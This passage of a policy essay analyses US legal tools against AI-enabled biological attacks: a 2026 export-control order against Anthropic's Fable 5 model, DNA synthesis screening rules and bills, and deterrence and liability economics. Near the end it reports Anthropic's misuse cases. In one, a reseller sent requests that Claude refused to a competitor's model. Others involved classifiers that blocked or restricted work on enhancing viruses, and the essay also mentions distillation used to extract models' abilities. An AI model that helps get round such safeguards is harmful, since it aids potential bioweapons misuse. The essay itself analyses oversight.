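Lutnick's order assumed that a foreigner who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Neither Congress nor a court had confirmed this. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, or any access to the running model.

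The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology. But they stay on the developer's servers when a customer asks a question, so a control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees who worked with them and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could also have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

He thinks a model's answers may be controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign user something necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks, that information arguably falls within the regulations' definition. This is close to Bloomfield and colleagues' view of biological know-how. His argument would justify controlling some answers, but a ban on all use would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was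 the factual point in dispute.

Access is the hardest thing for the government to treat as an export, because export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, develops this objection in detail. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Customers of Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code.

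Commerce could answer that a determined user can copy much of a model without seeing the weights, through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The blog essay compares this to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly can't read. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to source code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

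This argument is strong on the text of the rules but weaker on the danger, because Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities in this way. Commerce has a real problem to solve, but its existing definitions don't fit it well.

The essay also rejects Rozenshtein's theory about answers as a defence of this order. The letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and it specified no controlled items that the answers might help someone develop. Answers also don't exist until a user asks for them, so before then the user has at most potential access to them. These objections weaken the June letter more than the theory behind it, because most of them wouldn't apply to a narrower order covering only answers that contain unpublished know-how about listed pathogens. The legal case for using export controls may therefore be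 stronger for biological misuse than it was in the government's one use of them against AI models, which concerned cyberattacks.

The provisions Lutnick cited also fit poorly. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter covered every foreign national, including people from Britain and Canada, and didn't say which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A frontier model may well qualify, but that doesn't determine whether a particular transaction is an export.

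The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exemption for widely disseminated software. It argues elsewhere that customers never receive the model, and if so, Anthropic has hardly disseminated it. A lawyer can argue both points in the alternative, but a judge would be unlikely to accept both.

Another statute might not have served the government any better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, imposed under a law on economic emergencies, already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

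Rozenshtein and the blog essay both consider the weights subject to export controls and doubt that ordinary remote use is an export. They therefore disagree less than their wording suggests when Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and the essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain".

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the order, saying that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

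Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the usual court review of government agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond both the export-control act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. Commerce could send a similar letter, and its legality would be just as uncertain.

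### The abandoned rule on weights

The government had once tried to control models through a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule dealt mostly with chips but also put some model weights on the control list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that no existing model had yet reached that level.

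Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computing power than the strongest published one. This was a crude form of the marginal-risk argument that used computing power as a measure of danger. The government would not restrict a closed model when foreigners could download something at least as powerful. If developers published larger models, the threshold would rise, loosening the controls on closed models.

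In May 2025 the Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The formal rescission came only in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that BIS then removed the control on model weights along with the rest of the framework. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still contained that control, though his department had said it would not enforce it. Reviving the control would not have achieved the same result as the letter, because customers never receive the weights.

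### The bill on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would close part of the gap by letting BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled items remotely, as well as when someone ships the items to them. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it had not cleared the Senate by 17 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

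The bill is awkward for the government's position in June. BIS had asked Congress to pass it, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to control the remote use of chips. If Commerce needed a new law for that, it is hard to see how it already had authority over the remote use of models. A challenger would surely raise this in court, though it isn't conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have.

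BIS then issued a rule on chips without waiting for the Senate. The rule, dated 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already have such chips may need permission to keep serving these customers. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the law supports every part of the change.

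Even if the courts uphold this rule, their decision won't settle whether BIS can control the use of a model. The chips in a Malaysian data centre left the United States, and BIS is setting conditions on what happens to them afterwards. When a customer abroad uses a closed model running in Virginia, no comparable object has crossed the border.

### A quick power with a narrow reach

Sceptics can draw support from the June episode, which counts against the claim that existing law can be used only after a catastrophe. The government took a frontier model off the market on a Friday evening with a letter, under a 2018 statute, before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. It didn't have to prove anyone's intent.

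But the order restricted a developer because of what its customers might do, which is not the use-based regulation that Perault defends. A sceptic who cites the episode to show that existing law is sufficient is relying on an unusually severe preventive rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

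The government has also published no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to export. Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, describes two it could adopt. One is the marginal-risk test that Anthropic's defence relied on. Under the other, a dangerous ability would be enough to justify control, even if other models had it too. That would cover far more models, but Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model adds something new may come too late. It is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

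Anthropic argued that if the government treated every narrow weakness as it had treated this one, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The company says perfect resistance to such techniques is probably impossible currently, so it is hard to see which model would pass. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already examine frontier models before release, but Hoefer notes that no published standard links their findings to particular restrictions. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out the process in a statute.

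Export law is also a poor tool against domestic attackers. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If it could have, an American like Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria by post from Ohio, would have kept his access. That may change, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. As these checks improve, a similar order would do less to stop American attackers, while British safety testers would still need a licence.

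Export controls also mostly don't cover open-weight models, because published information is exempt. The abandoned rule on weights made the same exception. BIS could perhaps send a developer a letter before the developer published a dangerous model, but officials would have to learn of the plan in time. A letter sent after publication would achieve little. The risk of a sudden order might even make open release the safer commercial choice for a developer, an incentive that a government afraid of misuse should not want to create.

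## Orders of synthetic DNA and the rules for screening them

Export controls largely don't reach an attacker inside the United States who uses an open-weight model, but he still needs a pathogen or toxin. One way to get it is to order synthetic DNA, so the rules for companies that sell it are a good test of the claim that existing law is enough. That test is also separate from the argument about AI, because a supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the customer whether or not he used AI to plan it.

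### What suppliers sell and what they check

A customer sends a DNA synthesis company a sequence as a text file, and the company makes the DNA or RNA and ships it. Researchers use this material to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. Some laboratories instead buy a benchtop synthesiser, which makes the material on site.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders in two steps. Software first compares the order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a "sequence of concern", the supplier's staff check whether the customer belongs to a genuine scientific institution and has a good reason for the order. According to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the 2024 federal framework first defined a sequence of concern as one whose closest match in the database was an agent or toxin on the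 select-agent or export-control list, and which no unregulated organism shared. Without the exception for shared sequences, the software would flag many harmless orders, because related organisms have much of their DNA in common.

Screening depends heavily on checking the customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and that its software catches 95 percent of dangerous sequences but wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 1,000 false alarms and, most likely, the attacker's order. Some of the other customers would be scientists with every right to study a dangerous pathogen, so the sequence alone can't show whether an order is legitimate.

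Scientists published ways of rebuilding viruses from synthetic DNA more than 20 years ago, long before chatbots could help anyone do it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group campaigning for a screening law, puts the number of people who can already engineer pandemic viruses at about 100,000 in its *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). Scholars who stress tacit knowledge would think that figure far too high. The danger already exists without AI if the figure is roughly right, but if it is much too high because the skill is rare, screening becomes more valuable as AI spreads the skill.

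### From good practice to a condition of funding

The select-agent rules, which Congress tightened after Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague by post, cover some synthetic DNA. A supplier may not send an unregistered customer genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But the rules impose no general duty to screen orders, and a supplier that doesn't screen may not know what it is making. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for "clearer" authority to regulate synthesis under the select-agent statutes. A sceptic could argue from the word "clearer" that agencies already have some of this power. If they do, they haven't used it to make every supplier screen.

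Screening developed as a voluntary practice. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. The US government issued guidance in 2010 that it called a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The health department revised this guidance in 2023, and its ASPR page, *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, presents customer and sequence checks as recommendations.

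The first requirement grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) from the White House science office, OSTP. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the requirement as a condition of federal life sciences funding, under which recipients had to buy their DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance.

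President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but kept the idea of screening. In May 2025 he signed an order on biological research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained that more than 400 days had passed since the order and that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

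In the meantime, it was unclear whether even the old version still applied. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* treats Trump's order as having cancelled the funding requirement, while the California committee's staff wrote in June 2026 that suppliers to federally funded researchers still had to comply. A stricter standard in the 2024 framework, due to start on 13 October 2026, would have required suppliers to screen for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

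### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a national policy called NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of the genetic code), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and the suppliers, so a company can no longer just declare that it complies.

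The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That gives universities a strong reason to watch what their staff order. The duties are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It "encourages" suppliers to screen all orders, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) finds nothing in the text that enforces this. No federal rule requires a supplier with only private customers to screen the DNA sequences they order, although someone like Harris could not lawfully get plague bacteria by post today. A later president can rewrite the policy, and NIST must do its part only if it has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*,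 calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding will arrive.

### The letter of June 2026

Several months before the new policy, the heads of rival AI companies asked Congress for a law in an open letter dated 3 June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, David Baker, a Nobel laureate who designs proteins, and Christine Wormuth, a former army secretary who now runs NTI, also signed.

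The signatories asked Congress to require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences and to keep records, which would let investigators connect orders that look harmless individually. They wanted Congress to act "this session", and urged states to base any state rules on the existing federal guidelines so that suppliers would not face conflicting laws.

The letter makes more cautious claims about AI than some of its signatories have made elsewhere. It calls the evidence of immediate danger "genuinely mixed" and describes a "real possibility" that knowledge will stop being a barrier. Because of that wording, people who disagree about AI could more easily sign the letter, and HEAL Security notes that AI sceptics did, but the letter also does not prove that experts agree chatbots are dangerous.

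The executives had little to lose by asking for this law, since it would regulate another industry. A critic could add that they would rather Congress regulate DNA suppliers than AI developers. Anthropic, at least, has asked for both. When it supported the California bill, it wrote that developers must build safeguards into models and pair them with protections such as screening.

### The bills

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026 (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Suppliers would undergo audits and support ways of detecting orders that a customer has split up, without exposing other customers' data (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity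 Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*). The bill would also have NIST set up a place to test biosecurity tools, and would order a review of federal powers over biological risks (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Its drafters call screening a "stopgap" to reduce the risk while the government works out a fuller system (U.S. Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*).

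The much milder Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) would produce voluntary standards, which might improve screening but would not require it.

California went further than Congress. AB 1864 became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The May 2026 version would have written the 2024 federal framework into state law by making every "should" in it a requirement for suppliers. It adopted the framework as it stood in September 2024 and excluded later federal changes. If that clause had survived, California would have been enforcing a document that the federal government replaced five weeks later. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) describes the final law more broadly, as relying on federal law, regulations or guidance that set screening standards, so legislators may have removed the problem.

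| Measure | Who has to screen | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers | Buyers can lose federal funding for up to five years | In force by stages until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers generally, under rules from the Commerce Department | Up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company | Pending in the Senate |
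| H.R. 3029 | Nobody, since the standards would be voluntary | None for failing to screen | Approved by the House Science Committee in April 2025; apparently no further |
| AB 1864 | Suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California | Up to $1,000 a day in the May 2026 version | State law |

NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a newer House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to limits on jurisdiction and general gridlock in Congress as reasons the bills have been held up. Disagreement about AI doesn't seem to have held them up. The California Assembly passed AB 1864 by 78 votes to 0, and the state Senate's health committee received no letters against it.

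### Why sceptics support screening

Dean Ball already wanted compulsory screening of DNA orders in early 2024, even though he thought language models gave an attacker very little help. He reasoned that physical goods are easier to control than software. A War on the Rocks article also argues that controls on DNA would achieve more than slowing frontier models, and it suggests considering export controls on the synthesis machines as well if countries fail to screen orders.

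*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute article in the Washington Examiner, makes a free-market case that universal screening serves both economic and security interests. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, gives one reason in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the business. He therefore wants Congress to require all suppliers to screen. Established suppliers would benefit from such a rule because they already pay for screening, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks. But the duty is narrow, and open standards and free software would limit the harm to small firms.

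Sceptics who support screening DNA orders have given up the strong form of the claim that existing law is enough. They accept a duty on companies that have hurt nobody, because punishing an attacker afterwards is inadequate. They don't have to accept duties on AI developers, since a DNA supplier can see what each customer orders, while a developer that publishes its model's weights can't see who uses the model or what they ask it to do.

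Screening rules also meet a16z's proposed standard, that legislators should wait for a demonstrated gap. Researchers have demonstrated one without anyone getting hurt. The California committee's analysis cites a 2025 survey in which only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers confirmed that they screened. Others may screen without having confirmed it. Members of the industry group claim about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity, so most DNA probably does come from companies that screen, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. The analysis also cites a trial by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which found that neither membership of the industry group nor a promise to comply was enough to keep dangerous sequences from illegitimate customers.

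### What screening would miss

Screening software does well on known threats. In a 2025 comparison cited in the committee's analysis, all six programs tested caught more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences in a government test set. AI may make screening harder, because design tools can produce sequences that resemble nothing in a database. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that the software missed some proteins that AI had redesigned. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* adds that the researchers had not shown the designs to be dangerous, and that companies sent out fixes before the study appeared. AI does add to the risk here, in a way unrelated to novices using chatbots, and this makes it a poor idea to fix one year's technical standard in law.

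Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who signed the June letter, welcomes the November policy but told *Science* that some of its key wording is vague. He worries about customers who split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole order. Shared records would help, but they would also expose what companies are working on unless the system protects their data.

Benchtop machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. NSTM-6 requires new machines to run only jobs that approved software has authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that many older machines are already in use, and the policy only encourages makers to buy them back or exchange them. She adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She would like more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

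California's Justice Department expected to spend $2.3 million a year enforcing AB 1864 after the first year, including $1 million for outside experts. Under the May version of AB 1864, a supplier that broke the rules every day for a year would have owed at most $365,000. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier screening bill in 2021, partly because it lacked workable funding, and questioned whether a patchwork of state and federal rules suited an international problem.

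That question applies to a federal law as well, since a buyer can look abroad. Hopkins expects access to the American market to have some of the effect of a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen. A foreign company with no American customers would have little reason to screen unless its own government required it. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing measures of their own. Even the campaign's supporters don't expect to reach every supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and they want to leave attackers unsure which suppliers don't.

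## Whether punishment and liability can prevent a catastrophe

Sceptics who treat a severe criminal law as protection are relying on deterrence, as are campaigners who want attackers to be unsure which DNA suppliers screen their orders. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, gave deterrence its standard economic form. A would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the severity of the sentence. Suppose a fraudster could gain $10,000 and risks a $50,000 fine. If the courts convict one fraudster in ten, the expected fine is $5,000 and the fraud is profitable. Convicting three in ten raises the expected fine to $15,000, which is more than the fraudster would gain.

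A government can deter crime by catching more offenders or by punishing them more harshly. Penalties for crimes involving weapons of mass destruction already run to life in prison and sometimes death, which leaves little room to make them harsher. There is more room to raise the chance of catching offenders, but that would do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

Deterrence works better on people with something to lose, such as Amodei's trained biologist, than on his disturbed loner. If Amodei is right that people like the loner would gain the skill, the threat of prison will have the least effect on the people AI makes dangerous. It should still deter many of the people an attacker might ask for help, such as a colleague with a laboratory key, because most of them expect to survive the attack and could then be prosecuted.

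### Four tests for lawsuits and rules

An AI developer expects to survive a catastrophe and has money, so the prospect of paying damages could make it careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 paper by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School (published in 1984), sets out when that prospect is enough. It compares liability, under which an injurer pays after the harm, with safety rules that apply beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

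The first test partly favours liability, because a developer knows its own model better than any official does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models a regulator who can't tell one firm's circumstances from another's and so must set the same standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. The sceptics make a similar argument when they complain about burdens on start-ups. But a developer doesn't know what its users intend. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, from October 2026, points out that the developer knows the model, the researcher knows the purpose of the project and the laboratory controls the experiment, so none of them has all the information. Governments may also know things about terrorist groups that no company knows. In Shavell's model,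 a safety standard can correct the mistake if firms underestimate a risk that the regulator understands.

Liability is a poor deterrent when the person who causes the harm can't pay for all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 exactly like one that costs them $30,000, because $30,000 is the most he can lose. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

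Liability is also a weak deterrent when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell notes that they may not sue when a harm is hard to trace or falls on many scattered people, and both would be true of an epidemic. Families might never learn whether the attacker had used a chatbot, or which one. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, its developer would have no record of him. Victims abroad would also have to find a court willing to hear them, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the law on compensation for AI harms that cross borders as underdeveloped.

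The sceptics' case for relying on liability is strongest on cost. Under negligence law, which makes only careless injurers pay, a court examines a firm's precautions only after someone has been harmed. A regulator also has to check firms where nothing has gone wrong, so negligence law is cheaper to enforce, as Shavell (2012) shows. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that lawsuits work better for very unlikely events, but that regulation is better where firms can't afford to pay for the harm they cause. These two rules of thumb conflict for a catastrophic attack, which is very unlikely but would cause more harm than any firm could pay for.

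### A precaution that the developer declines

Some invented figures show how much the limit on payment matters. Suppose a developer could spend $200 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. The expected benefit to society is

0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million

so the precaution is worth buying. But suppose the developer can pay at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt. Its own expected saving is then

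0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

and it declines to spend $200 million to save $50 million. It need not be wicked or badly informed to do this.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make the following sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, h is the harm, y is what the firm can pay, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the two. Shavell uses q for the chance that somebody sues, but q can also stand for the chance that a court makes the firm pay. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

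| Assumption | Developer's expected saving | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 million | No |
| A court would hold it liable only half the time | $25 million | No |
| It is a start-up that can pay only $1 billion | $0.5 million | No |
| It can pay the full $500 billion and is sure to be liable | $250 million | Yes |
| It can pay the full $500 billion, but a court would hold it liable only half the time | $125 million | No |
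| The precaution costs $20 million, and a court would hold it liable only half the time | $25 million | Yes |

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm would decline the $200 million precaution if it had less than an 80 percent chance of being held liable. The last row shows, though, that even a weak threat of liability can be enough to make a developer take cheap precautions.

Sceptics could make a stronger argument from negligence law. Shavell finds that limited assets matter less under negligence law than under strict liability, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing under negligence law. Strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Suppose the precaution costs $200 million, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.25 to 0.20 percent, and would be accepted by courts as due care. A developer that skips it expects to pay 0.25 percent of $100 billion, or $250 million.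 Taking the precaution removes that liability, so the developer spends the $200 million.

That result is fragile. If the chance of catastrophe without the precaution were 0.1 percent, the expected bill would be only $100 million and the developer would again decline the precaution. The developer would also have to guess what a future court will consider due care, and no settled standard exists for protecting a model against terrorists. A court might also hold the developer liable only for attacks that the precaution would have stopped, in which case its expected saving falls back to $50 million.

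A rule that required the precaution would avoid these problems, because it would apply even if the developer couldn't pay or no one sued. But the net gain to society in the example is only $50 million. Society would lose money if enforcing the rule cost more than that, or if officials required the precaution of a developer whose risk it would lower by only 0.03 percentage points.

Shavell concludes that combining regulation and liability is often best. The government can then set a lower standard than it would need without lawsuits, because the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. If firms have too few assets or are too unlikely to be sued, liability adds nothing to regulation. Liability alone is best only when firms can pay in full and are certain to be sued. His model somewhat understates the sceptics' case because it leaves out the cost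 of running a regulator, but a firm responsible for a pandemic would be far from able to pay in full and far from certain to be sued.

### Reputation, courts and officials

Sceptics reply that a developer whose model had helped a mass murderer would lose its customers long before any trial. This is true if the public learns which model he used, and customers don't need the proof that a court does. But a firm's customers and reputation are part of its value, and it can't lose more than its total value. Reputational damage therefore makes it more likely that the developer bears a loss, but doesn't raise the most it can lose.

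Some customers also prefer a less careful supplier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller that served virologists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The reseller's operators treated Claude's refusals as a defect and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Other evidence is better for the sceptics. Willems recalls in *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* that Anthropic at first redirected most biology and chemistry questions from Fable 5 to an older model, even though this kept legitimate scientists from its best product. Reputation or conscience evidently motivates some developers, but as Willems points out, the company most willing to help with dangerous work can stay out of any voluntary scheme.

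Liability law can also adapt. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* notes that plaintiffs are already suing AI companies under existing law, and warns that if they keep winning, only the richest developers will survive. The firm wants courts to presume that users, not developers, are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce. It also suggests that lawmakers consider capping damages and that courts make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

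These limits may suit copyright or defamation claims, but each would weaken the incentive in the worked example. A $10 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected saving from $50 million to $5 million. If a jury put 90 percent of the blame on the attacker, the developer would owe $50 billion rather than everything it could pay, and its expected saving would fall to $25 million. The attacker could not realistically pay the other $450 billion. The guide accepts that riskier situations may need special rules and mentions loss of life and society-wide harm, so its principles could allow an exception for mass-casualty attacks.

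No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer owes damages for a weapons attack. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, according to NTI, but a settlement sets no precedent. Still, the threat of lawsuits is real. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, says specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post may protect AI companies less, because they help create the content.

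Sceptics are right that officials make mistakes, and the late DNA-screening rules and the unexplained June order against Anthropic's models are recent examples. But judges and juries also make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable verdicts discourage firms from entering a market and from innovating. They propose safety standards that protect complying firms from some or all liability. A start-up might well prefer a standard it can read in advance to a jury's opinion of its precautions after a disaster.

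### What developers can see

The sceptics also reply that police can arrest people for attempt, conspiracy or possession before anyone is hurt. But somebody has to notice the preparations first, and in the ricin and plague cases that took some luck. AI developers may now be able to notice more, because their customers type their plans into the developers' computers.

Anthropic's five cases are the best public evidence of what a developer can see. The company says it knows of no other private company that had published such evidence before. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. The users hid their locations, but they were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological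 weapons*, is more alarming than the company's own conclusion that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

The first case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated, found the reseller, banned the accounts, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days.

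In the second case, the classifiers restricted a researcher planning bird flu work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave limited help. In the third, a customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also did little to hinder the work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge the motives of experts.

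Anthropic found these people, but they suffered little apart from losing their accounts. At least some of them were working on state-supported research, so their own governments were unlikely to prosecute them, and American police could not easily reach them. Finding a similar user in Ohio would be far more useful, because the FBI could question him. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Investigators who followed up every lead would spend most of their time on harmless research.

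Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. American law rarely requires anyone to report a suspected crime, though Willems mentions that chemical suppliers must report suspicious sales of certain regulated chemicals. No federal statute appears to require an AI developer to report a user who seems to be planning an attack, but the courts may create a similar duty. NTI reports that British Columbia brought a case against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company failed to alert police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge. If the province wins, developers with Canadian users will have a financial reason to call the police.

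If companies had to report only what they happened to discover, they would be safest not looking, and criminal law already gives them some reason not to. Companies required to look would have to read far more private conversations, and police would receive many reports about innocent users, such as novelists and students. a16z proposes protecting companies from liability for promptly reporting their models' failures to a federal agency. Congress could extend the same protection to reports about users, which would remove some of the legal risk of looking. No reporting duty would help with an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

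### What insurers will cover

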